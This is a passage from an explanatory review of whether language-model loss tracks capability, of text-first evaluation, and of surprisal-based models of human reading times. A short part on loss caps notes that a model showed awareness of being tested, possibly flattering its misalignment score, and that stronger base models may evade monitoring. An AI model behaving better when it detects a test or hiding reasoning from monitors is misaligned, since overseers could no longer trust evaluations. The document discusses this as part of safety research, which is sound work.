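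### How much progress does loss miss?

Ivanov tried to put a number on this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks so that anyone can run them. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). He measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted an equation of this form:

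capability score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in capability among models whose base models predict text equally well. Its estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about half as fast (52%, with a wide interval of 35% to 75%).

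Ivanov also checked whether the choice of text matters, using web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The results were much the same for each, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of code. But perplexities on individual datasets didn't always agree so closely, and OpenAI's figures come from a single company's codebase.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, perhaps partly because the models differ so much in size. A trillion-parameter model is likely to beat one with 8 billion on both loss and benchmarks, and this alone would produce a strong correlation. Among models of similar size, loss might predict scores much less accurately. The release date also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months. If developers tuned newer models more closely to the benchmarks, the resulting rise in scores would appear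 in c as a gain in capability.

If the result also held for the leading closed labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap made post-training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve. Labs would then have a strong reason to put more effort into both, and the gains at a fixed perplexity could well be larger than they were without a cap.

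### Loss as a forecast and as a limit

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a much better guide to ability than the amount of computation used in training, which several American laws use as a threshold. Better algorithms have let developers build more capable models with less computation. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

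*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, gives another reason to distrust computation as a measure of capability. It notes that two teams with the same computing budget can end up with models of very different abilities because of post-training. The study therefore estimates the best performance that developers reliably reach at each budget. This boundary has stayed stable over time for most tasks, except mathematical reasoning.

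Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit. Such a limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3, the stronger one. It would also be easy to get around. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could change how training winds down at the end, or train toward a somewhat different objective, and get a worse loss without a worse final product. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

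This is a serious problem for regulation but a smaller one for research, because psychologists and linguists who compare losses aren't usually dealing with developers who want their models to look bad. But developers can still make some of the same choices differently without meaning to mislead anyone, so two models may differ in loss for reasons that have little to do with what the models can do.

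Kaplan also worries that a cap would push labs toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the base models got stronger. He calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have made its score look better than it should. Stronger base models also carry a risk, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning is harder to monitor. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

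### Where people come in

The dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan does not depend on whether models resemble people. Pachocki defends perplexity by pointing to what good predictors go on to do, and Kaplan replies that they are sometimes less capable than worse predictors with more post-training. Neither argument would change if GPT-6.2 Astra assigned low probability to different lines of code from the ones that surprise a human programmer. OpenAI's test text is also poorly suited to testing for this likeness, because most research on human reading uses ordinary sentences rather than a company's software.

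The dispute also gives only limited support to the view that fit to text should come first. Low loss on OpenAI's code is direct evidence that a model predicts that code well, and GPT-4.5 does predict it better than o3, but low loss is only indirect evidence of ability. Anyone who values loss because it tends to produce capable models is treating task success as the real standard, and would have to prefer o3 given the task results. Someone who still puts fit to text first needs a reason to care about the text itself.

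## Why should fit to text come first?

One reason to care about text for its own sake is that text may be all there is to language. Borchmann takes this view from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), and uses it to argue that researchers should compare language models with text before they compare them with minds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language is everything that people say and write.
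2. Frequency of use is the main force that organizes it.
3. A language model learns to match the frequencies in a corpus, so it is directly a model of text.
4. Researchers should test a model first against the thing it directly models.

Borchmann never states the last step outright, but his argument depends on it. Without it, he has explained what a language model is but not how to test one.

### Mańczak's view of language

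Mańczak defined language as "the totality of all that is said and written". He rejected both Ferdinand de Saussure's view of language as a system of signs and Chomsky's view that language is located in the speaker's mind. He argued that linguists who say they study such a system actually study texts, and that they mistake the product of their analysis for what they are analyzing. He saw a grammar as a summary that linguists write after analyzing texts, and he left the study of speakers' brains to other sciences.

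Mańczak also thought that a rule of grammar is just a frequent pattern and an exception a rare one. When enough people make the same error, it becomes the norm. His favorite evidence came from the Romance languages. The Latin verb *ambulare*, "to walk", wore down in everyday use to *aller* in French, *andare* in Italian and *andar* in Spanish. It also survived as a riding term for a horse's amble, where it kept a more regular form (*ambler*, *ambiare*, *amblar*) because it was rare. The comparison is a good one because the source word and the languages are the same while the frequency differs. But it depends on the etymology, which scholars have disputed since the 16th century. Mańczak counted about sixty rival proposals.

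The claim about frequency matters because a model improves its cross-entropy score by matching frequencies. If language were organized by something else, a model could score well and miss it. Borchmann supports the claim partly with psychology, citing findings that people process frequent patterns faster and that children learn them earlier. This is slightly awkward because he wants comparisons with cognition to come second, but he is proposing an order for evaluating models, so he can still use evidence about people elsewhere.

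### Synthesis validates analysis

Mańczak said that linguists should accept an analysis of language only if someone can use it to produce language. He drew an analogy with chemistry. A chemist would dismiss a layman's claim that water contains four elements, because chemists have made water from two.

His example was the sentence "sincerity may frighten the boy", which Chomsky took ten pages to analyze in a 1965 book. Mańczak said that five simple rules were enough to build it:

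- A noun can take a third-person verb that agrees with it in number.
- A few verbs, including "may", take an infinitive without "to".
- Transitive verbs, such as "frighten", take a noun.
- A noun can take an article, under conditions that grammar books list.
- The article goes before its noun, the infinitive after its verb, and so on.

The comparison is less damaging to Chomsky than it looks. The same five rules also produce "the boy may frighten sincerity", which is very odd, and a longer analysis might be worth having if it explained why that sentence is odd. The "and so on" also leaves out much of English word order.

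Borchmann claims that large language models have finally supplied the synthesis. They write coherent text after learning from text alone, with no deep structures programmed in. They also pass a harder test than Mańczak's rules do. A model's probabilities over all strings add up to 1, so it can make good sentences more likely only by making other strings less likely.

Engineers know what text and training method they used to build a language model, but they mostly don't know what structures formed inside the network. The success of these models shows that text and a suitable learner are enough to produce more text. It doesn't rule out that the network has learned something like grammatical rules, and it is even weaker evidence about how people produce language.

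Frequency alone wasn't enough either. Borchmann notes that n-gram models, which count short sequences of words, could not represent the similarity between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". He credits the newer models' success to their ability to represent such similarities, which he calls analogy. This fits Mańczak's wider theory, which also gave analogy a role in language change, but it makes frequency only one of two factors.

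### What would the first test be?

Borchmann puts cognitive comparisons second, but writes that he does not aim "to declare cognitive comparisons invalid". He names no metric or test procedure for evaluating models on text, and doesn't say how well a model must do before it can be compared with people. Cross-entropy appears in his paper only as the quantity that training minimizes. His closest statement to a criterion is that a model should have mastered the "internal, relational logic of the textual world it was given", but he doesn't explain how to measure that.

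Borchmann's argument supports two obvious measures of fit to text, cross-entropy on held-out text and a comparison of generated text with human text. These can disagree. A model that writes gibberish one time in ten can pass the first test but plainly fails as a synthesis of language. Someone who follows Borchmann would probably have to run both tests and decide what to do when they rank models differently.

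### Which variety of language?

Others have reached a similar order without drawing on Mańczak. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) start by asking what a language model models, and answer that it models a variety of language. They define a variety as a population of texts, including speech and signing, picked out by facts about how people produced them, mainly who the speakers or writers were (dialect), the situation (register) and the time (period). Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are a variety, and so is English as a whole.

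Every corpus is a sample of some variety of language, even if nobody chose that variety, though it may be a poor sample. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a training corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. A developer might call a model trained on this corpus a model of English, but a corpus with other proportions, or one made of late-night phone calls, would represent a different variety.

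For anyone measuring fit to text, the choice of variety can decide which model wins. Take two hypothetical models, with losses in bits per token:

| Test text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| American English | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| British English | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% American, 10% British | 3.06 | 3.2 |
| Half and half | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Model A is better on the mostly American mixture and worse on the even one. Both results are correct, but the scores don't mean much until a researcher says which variety the model is supposed to represent. The researcher then has to draw the test text from all of that variety's major dialects and registers.

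Grieve and colleagues contrast their "models of language use" with the "models of language cognition" that other linguists discuss. They prefer to focus on use because they think it matters more directly for building and deploying models. This supports giving text more attention, but they don't argue that comparisons with cognition have to wait. A psychologist with no interest in deployment could accept everything they say about varieties of language and still begin by comparing models with human reading times.

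### The problem a model was trained to solve

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, come closer to Borchmann's order. They think the way to understand an intelligent system is to look at the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. In experiments, they remember locations better than scrub jays, relatives that depend less on buried seeds. For a language model, the problem is predicting the next word of internet text.

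They apply this to the question of whether models resemble people. Asking directly, "is this model like a human?", is a poor method in their view, and they propose two steps instead:

1. Use experiments suggested by the training problem to describe the model in its own terms.
2. Ask in what ways that description is like a human and in what ways it is not.

They give three reasons for starting with the model. First, most of a model's behavior is human-like in some respects and not in others, so an experimenter who asks whether the model is human-like can usually find the answer they hoped for. Second, tests written for people are designed to catch the mistakes people make, and may miss mistakes that only a model would make. Third, an experimenter who assumes that a model is the same kind of thing as a person will tend to interpret every failure as a sign that the model is a slightly worse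 version of a person.

McCoy and colleagues' main example of the first step uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other. They predicted that models would do better when the decoded message was likely text. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then made very unlikely ones by shuffling the words in those versions ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

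Bayes' rule suggests why. For a coded message and a possible answer,

p(answer | message) ∝ p(message | answer) × p(answer)

In a cipher, the first factor on the right should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, which makes the second factor irrelevant. But a model has only an imperfect estimate of the first factor, so the general likelihood of the answer affects the result. One correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To make up some numbers, suppose a model treats the coded message as nine times likelier under "chanted", but treats the sentence with "changed" as 20 times likelier to begin with. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favor of "changed", and the model gets it wrong. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally do this calculation.)

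*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the journal version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, covers five models and finds the same pattern in other tasks. When GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely answers and 2% for unlikely ones. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the ones people use most online, and under 3% with any other shift. A third prediction was that unlikely inputs would also lower accuracy, but this effect was usually small or absent, and in two of the counting tests in the 2023 paper it was slightly reversed.

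McCoy and colleagues carried out only the first of their two steps. They tested no people on these tasks, so they say they can't make strong claims about how models and people differ. They suspect that people show most of the same effects, but more weakly. For example, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter got the candle, which is much like turning "chanted" into "changed".

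### Later tests

A year later, the same group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. How common a task was affected accuracy much less than before, but the effect returned when the group made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

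They also counted the tokens o1 used while working. When it had to make acronyms from the first or second letters of words, it was right at least 99.9% of the time on both tasks, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which people seldom use to make acronyms. The accuracy of GPT-4 and o1 is presumably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, some of which may decode all these sentences perfectly. But the claim was only that some cases are harder for models than others, and token counts can still show this when stronger models make few or no mistakes.

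Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, removed the message altogether. They gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and looked at how much probability each model gave to each of the 26 possible shifts, counting a shift of zero. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so whatever preference remains must come from the model. With enough strings, their estimate comes to roughly

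preference for a shift ∝ exp(average log-probability the model gives that shift)

A model with no preference would give each shift 1/26. All three models had clearly uneven preferences, which supports the idea that models' expectations carry over to tasks where they are of no use. But the pattern differed from model to model. If the preferences simply reflected how often each shift occurs on the web, the patterns would probably be more alike, so details of each model's training probably matter too.

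None of these experiments measures fit to text. McCoy and colleagues put "understand the model as a text predictor" before "compare it with people", but a researcher could do the first without computing a held-out loss. They used GPT-2's probabilities only to decide which answers counted as likely, and then measured accuracy.

### Is language the same thing as text?

A critic who accepts Chomsky's view that language is knowledge in the mind can reject Borchmann's argument from the start. On this view, a model of text models what people do with language, and calling text "language" doesn't change that. Borchmann complains that critics judge models by standards taken from contestable theories, but his own definition of language also comes from a theory that his critics contest.

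Borchmann's best reply is that theories of mental grammar have not produced a system that writes English, while learning from text has. That is a strong reason to study text, but critics such as Chomsky argued that a statistical model could predict text without explaining what makes a sentence grammatical.

But the argument doesn't need the definition. Developers train base models to match a corpus, whatever one thinks language is. Grieve and colleagues adopt a definition much like Mańczak's, but only as one approach that linguists can take. Without the definition, though, a good score shows only that the model is good at text, not whether it has captured language.

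Borchmann also defines linguistics in a way that favors his conclusion. He counts a claim as linguistic only if it makes testable predictions about texts or about observable properties of utterances. How long a reader's eyes rest on a word is neither, so by his definition research on reading is psychology. He grants that psychology is valuable, but his definition gives psychologists no reason to treat their own evidence as secondary.

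### Skewed samples

No corpus comes close to containing everything people say and write. Most speech leaves no record, and the web overrepresents some groups and kinds of writing. Borchmann accepts this and calls the models "incomplete in practice". As a remedy, he again follows Mańczak and proposes selecting texts by their circulation and influence.

Weighting text by circulation makes an article with a million readers count for far more than one with ten, even though each was written once, so the target becomes closer to what people read than to what they write. That may well be a better target, but it moves the standard for text some way toward human experience, which was supposed to come later.

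Grieve and colleagues would instead balance the corpus across dialects and registers. The two methods can conflict, since a dialect with few speakers and no newspapers has little circulation. Grieve and colleagues would also let developers give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, or to outlooks that a society wants to encourage. A corpus weighted this way represents the language people would like a model to use, and a low loss on it shows that the model fits that language.

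Skewed training data is not in itself an objection to testing on text. If a researcher can assemble a good sample of the language variety she cares about, a model trained on a bad sample will do poorly on it, so the test will detect the skew. The harder problem is choosing the variety, because the texts don't determine which one to test.

### Models that no longer imitate a corpus

Borchmann opens with GPT and Claude, but the versions people use are post-trained. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) attribute recent advances in reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning on top of next-token prediction. That later stage no longer trains a model to match any collection of human text, so it is hard to see why fit to a corpus should be the model's first test.

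In 2023 McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because next-word prediction took up much more of the training and, they conjectured, probably shaped models more. The o1 results give this conjecture some support, because the effects of text probability persisted after a good deal of reinforcement learning. But McCoy and colleagues concluded more broadly from o1 that a full account of a system has to consider every kind of optimization that went into it.

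That reply keeps their method but gives up Borchmann's conclusion. It leads to Chan and colleagues' view that correctness is a fair test of a post-trained model. Raters' preferences also become a fair test once they have shaped the model. If we judge models by how they were trained, then fit to text comes first only for base models, and research models and commercial products may need different standards.

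Grieve and colleagues count dialogue with ChatGPT as a new variety of language, which they describe as much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. One could therefore argue that a post-trained model still models a variety of language, though an unusual one. But the model writes half of that dialogue itself, and it can hardly fail to fit its own output, so the test would be too easy to be worth running.

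### Does construction settle the standard?

Even for a base model, how developers built it doesn't settle how people should judge it. A mercury thermometer most directly shows how far a liquid has expanded, but people judge it by how well it shows the temperature. Similarly, a language model could directly model text and still be most valuable for predicting people's reading times.

Borchmann rightly says that nobody requires a calculator to understand "1+2" before accepting that it is useful. But people judge calculators by whether their answers are right, which is neither fit to text nor likeness to a mind.

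Knowing how something was made helps predict where it will fail. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so someone who knows that a thermometer contains mercury won't trust it in a Siberian winter. McCoy and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. They don't oppose testing models for whatever abilities people want, but they say the tests should take into account what the models were trained to do. People might not otherwise think to check whether a model finds a cipher harder to decode when the answer is an unlikely sentence.

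Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where the results are hard to check. Bubeck also says that one well-known set of failures, reported by researchers at Apple, came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't share. If he is right, saying that a model was trained to predict text is too general to explain those failures, and anyone who explains a model's behavior by its training needs to know the details of that training.

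The way language models are built is a good reason to test them on text early, but a much weaker reason to choose between them by their text scores when a researcher wants a model for something else.

### Text is human behavior

The contrast between text and people may also seem mistaken, because people wrote the corpus. A model that predicts it is predicting human behavior, so cross-entropy already compares the model with humans. The corpus even has advantages over laboratory data, since it is enormous and nobody wrote it for an experimenter.

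This is true but incomplete, because a corpus combines the writing of many people. Suppose half of all writers always spell a word "colour" and the other half always spell it "color". If the earlier text contains no clues, the model that best fits the corpus gives each spelling 50% the first time the word comes up, and its average surprisal is 1 bit. A model that resembles one British writer might give "colour" 99%. Its surprisal is about 0.01 bits for half the texts and 6.6 bits for the other half, an average of 3.3 bits. The second model is much more like a person but fits the text much worse.

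Text also leaves out most of how people write and read it. A published sentence doesn't record where the writer paused, what they deleted or how long a reader took to understand it. Two systems could assign identical probabilities to every text and still work in completely different ways, so finding out which works more like a person requires measurements other than text.

Borchmann could accept that text is human behavior and still put fit to text first, because he would only be putting one kind of human data before another. But describing text as human behavior is becoming less accurate. Grieve and colleagues expect people to write more and more with the help of models, and they count the results as part of the language, just as earlier technologies such as writing added new registers. Mańczak's definition also makes it hard to exclude a chatbot's article once people publish and read it.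 A model could then fit the language better partly because the language had moved toward the models, so a low loss on new text would be weaker evidence that the model resembles people.

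## Do models that predict text better also read more like people?

Models that predict text better also read more like people, but only up to a point. Among small or briefly trained models, those that predict text better also tend to better predict how long people spend on each word. Among larger models trained on more text, the relationship usually reverses, and models with lower loss predict reading times less well. The two findings are probably parts of one curve, though they looked contradictory at first.

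### Surprisal theory

John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) proposed that a word's difficulty depends on its surprisal. In the usual form of the theory, difficulty is proportional to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds the same delay, whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes a strong version in which surprisal accounts for every source of difficulty, including rare words and complicated grammar.

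There is good evidence that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, meaning words to which a language model gave a lower probability. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a study by Wilcox and others that found this link in eleven languages, and one by Shain and others that found a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time across more than 2.2 million measurements of English readers. But the delay is small. Timkey and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2 ms per bit of surprisal for GPT-2, while a reader's first visit to a word usually lasts up to 250 ms.

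A model's loss is its average surprisal, while its fit to readers depends on how surprisal varies from word to word. Suppose one model gives three words surprisals of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and another gives them 4, 8 and 12. The second model's loss is twice as high, but both predict the same delays if each bit adds half as many milliseconds for the second. So a lower loss does not mathematically guarantee a better fit to readers.

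### How the test works

In self-paced reading, a volunteer sees a text one word at a time. Each press of the space bar reveals the next word and turns the previous one into dashes. The time between presses counts as the reading time. This needs no special equipment, but people can't look back as they normally would.

Researchers derive several measures from eye tracking, which records where people look on an ordinary page. First fixation duration is the length of the first look at a word. Gaze duration adds any further looks before the eyes leave the word for the first time. Total reading time also includes later returns to the word.

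Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers have to separate those effects from the effect of surprisal. They fit a regression of roughly this form:

reading time = a + b × length + c × log frequency + d × surprisal + the same terms for the previous word + error

The terms for the previous word are there because a difficult word often slows the reader on the next one, an effect called spillover. Researchers fit the regression once without surprisal and once with it, and record the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the observed reading times have become. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gain for n reading times is

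gain = (n ÷ 2) × ln(unexplained variance without surprisal ÷ unexplained variance with it)

With 100,000 reading times, cutting the unexplained variance by 1% gives a gain of about 500. Total gains grow with the amount of data, so they are useful for ranking models on one dataset but of little use for judging which of two datasets a model fits better.

### The reversal

Research of this kind began with very simple models. In 2003, McDonald and Shillcock found that people read a word faster if it often follows the word before it. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, recount how the results changed as models improved. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell compared n-gram models with neural ones and found that the fit to reading times improved steadily as perplexity fell. Other studies up to about 2021, including some with small transformers,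 found much the same.

Then exceptions appeared, first in Japanese and then with GPT-2. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two English datasets. In the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read ten stories, about 10,000 words in all, at their own pace. In the Dundee Corpus, ten people read 67 newspaper editorials, about 51,000 words, while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. On both datasets, every step up in size within a family made the fit to the reading data worse.

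The pattern was less consistent between model families. OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size, and they also predicted human reading better. Low perplexity doesn't necessarily make a model a poor predictor of reading, and the training data seems to matter too.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, looked for the turning point using eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained them on the same text in the same order and saved copies during training. Most of the models fit human reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, when their size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each larger model fit worse than the next smaller one.

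Oh and Schuler also trained some smaller models from scratch. The smallest kept improving until about 2,000 steps and then leveled off, presumably because they lacked the capacity to get much better at prediction. Among these smallest models, as in earlier studies, better predictors of text fit readers better. When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to readers against perplexity, models of different sizes fell on one continuous curve, with fit rising and then falling as perplexity improved. The earlier studies had mostly tested models on the rising part.

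The peak at two billion tokens may not generalize, because Oh and Schuler tested only English and left word frequency out of these regressions. They note that including word frequency could move the peak. The reversal itself has held up better than the peak's location. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* that later work found the same reversal in models whose training text had been filtered to exclude the test passages, so leaked test text doesn't explain it.

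### Which words cause the trouble?

In their first study, Oh and Schuler found that larger models predicted reading times worst for names. After "Elvis", a model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so it predicts almost no delay. People still slow down at names, perhaps because they recall what they know about the person. Larger models also predicted too little delay for other nouns and adjectives. On these groups of words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's.

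Large models have the opposite problem with some function words, where the predicted delays are too long. Large and small models give similar surprisals to words like "could" and "should". But the large models' surprisals are lower overall, so the regression has to assign more milliseconds to each bit to match the total reading time. That higher rate lengthens the predicted delay at "could", so a large model can fit the word worse than a small model that gives it about the same probability.

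### Superhuman memory

Better prediction makes models fit human reading worse. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), attribute this to two kinds of memory. Large models retain far more of their training text than people retain of what they read, and they have nearly perfect access to earlier words in the text they are processing.

Their example of the first is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, while a reader who doesn't know the fact gives it 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) The surprisals are

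−log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits for the model

−log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits for the reader

The model predicts the text about Elvis well but underestimates the reader's delay. At 3 ms per bit, it predicts a delay of about 0.5 ms, when the actual delay is about 20 ms.

Readers also differ from one another, so even a model that perfectly matched their average probabilities would predict too little delay. Suppose one reader in five knows the fact and gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, while the other four give it 0.01. The five readers' average delay is 16 ms, but their average probability is 0.19, which corresponds to 2.4 bits and a delay of only 7 ms. This happens because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms.

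Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Even the two billion tokens at Oh and Schuler's peak are well over ten times the child's total. Models can also memorize some passages after seeing them only a few times. Oh and Linzen cite a study of readers with expertise in biology or physics. Training a model on some textbooks from the reader's field improved its fit to these readers, but training it on too many made the fit worse again.

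The second kind of memory matters when a text repeats itself. A transformer can look up any earlier word in its context directly, and the record doesn't fade. If a passage appears twice, the model may give each word of the second copy a probability close to 1. People also read a passage faster the second time, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word. A similar gap between model and reader may appear when a minor character returns after 200 pages of a novel.

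If memory is the problem, a model with a worse memory should fit readers better. Several studies that Oh and Linzen cite found this when they gave recent words extra weight or fed the model only the last few words. But the result isn't universal. Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, tested the multilingual model mGPT against the reading times of 45 Chilean readers of Spanish. The standardized effect of surprisal on total reading time fell from 0.087 when the model had the whole preceding passage to 0.062 with ten words and 0.050 with three. The measure may explain part of the disagreement, since total reading time includes returns to a word after the reader has taken in more of the passage. mGPT, a fairly weak model by current standards, may also have little excess memory to remove.

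Less training data isn't a complete remedy either. Steuer (2025), in *Developmental, Typological, and Diachronic Applications of Cognitively Plausible Language Models*, tested models trained on roughly the amount and kind of language a child might encounter. A gap remained between how much the models had learned about language and how well they fit people, and it was widest for reading times. Oh and Linzen accept that the evidence for their account is preliminary and mostly correlational. They propose asking readers what they know about a subject and then timing them on sentences about it, which would show directly whether "Tupelo" slows down readers who haven't heard of it.

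### Garden-path sentences

The largest known gap between models and readers involves garden-path sentences, which lead people to the wrong structure at first. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. At "was" they discover that somebody served lamb to the girl. Linguists measure the difficulty by comparing reading times with those for a clear version, which here begins "The girl who was fed the lamb".

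Timkey and colleagues use data from Huang and others, who had 2,000 people read several types of garden-path sentence at their own pace. In sentences like this one, people took over 300 ms longer to read "was" and the next two words than in the clear version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher. At 2 ms per bit, this predicts a delay of 8 ms, nearly 40 times too small.

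At that rate, the surprisals would have to differ by 150 bits to predict 300 ms, which means the three words would have to be about 10^45 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the clear one. It is hard to believe that anyone's expectations about English differ that much between the two sentences, unless the reader has completely ruled out the right structure before reaching "was".

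Timkey and colleagues tested something close to that possibility. They used models that predict words from an explicit grammatical analysis of the sentence so far, and varied how many analyses the models kept, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted delay, but the delay was still orders of magnitude too small. The same was true when the researchers deleted every analysis that led to the correct reading. They conclude that when people notice the mistake, they probably do something extra that surprisal doesn't capture, such as working out the structure again.

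This counts against one part of Oh and Linzen's account. They suggest that models handle garden paths easily because they can consider several structures at once, but a model restricted to one structure still predicted far too little delay. (Linzen co-wrote both papers.) The result also shifts part of the explanation for the failure from the models to surprisal theory. If people need extra time to repair a misreading, even a model with exactly human expectations would fail this test.

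### Do readers predict less than models do?

Another explanation for the reversal is that ordinary reading doesn't draw on much context. Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect the statistics of very short word sequences. They note that the eyes usually leave a word within 250 ms, and that the brain needs over 100 ms to plan the movement. The decision to move on therefore comes while the brain is still responding to the previous word, which leaves little time to combine everything read so far into a prediction.

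They tested this on two sets of eye-tracking data, one from 470 people reading short passages and the other from 14 people reading a novel. In the first set, reading times correlated more strongly with how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it than with statistics based on three to five words.

Michaelov and Levy then tested many neural models at different points in training. For each saved copy, they measured how closely its surprisals tracked reading times and how closely its surprisals tracked those of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. Across the copies of the Pythia models, these two measures had a correlation of 0.993 for gaze duration on the short passages. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies from neighboring points in training resemble each other, and any two quantities that rise and fall together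 during training will correlate strongly. But the same pattern appeared in two other families of models and in the novel.

Hopton and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing how well a word's surprisal in context and its surprisal based on frequency alone predict gaze duration in eleven languages. Earlier studies had usually taken the first from a language model and the second from a database of word counts, so a difference between them could have come from the different sources. Hopton and colleagues took both from mGPT. They had the model generate text and estimated how often each word would appear in it, using the model's probabilities at each step as well as the words it generated.

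The source of the frequencies matters a lot for rare words. With frequencies from the database, the context "The soup was seasoned with" lowers the surprisal of "salt" and "coriander" by nearly the same amount, 11.7 and 11.5 bits. With frequencies from mGPT, the reductions are 16.7 and 22.9 bits. The model's own text contained a lot of Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which makes English words look rarer than they are, so Hopton and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for this. Frequency from either source predicted gaze duration better than surprisal in context did.

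That fits the idea that readers use little context, but the comparison doesn't appear to control for word length. Common words tend to be short, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may be due to length. Portillo López did include length and found that surprisal and frequency had about equal effects. The standardized effect was 0.087 for surprisal and 0.066 or 0.090 for frequency, depending on the word list used for the counts. Those figures are for total reading time, so the two studies don't directly conflict, but together they make it seem premature to claim strongly that frequency matters more than context.

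### Human-like predictions inside large models

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally read its prediction from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also read predictions from the earlier layers of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. They took the network's state at each layer, skipped the remaining layers, and applied the final step that turns a state into probabilities.

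The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood per word, in thousandths, for some of their data. In the Maze task, people choose the plausible next word from two candidates. This takes longer than ordinary reading and seems to require more attention to context.

| Human data | Second fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.8 | 7.1 |
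| Natural Stories, Maze task | 4.3 | 31.8 |

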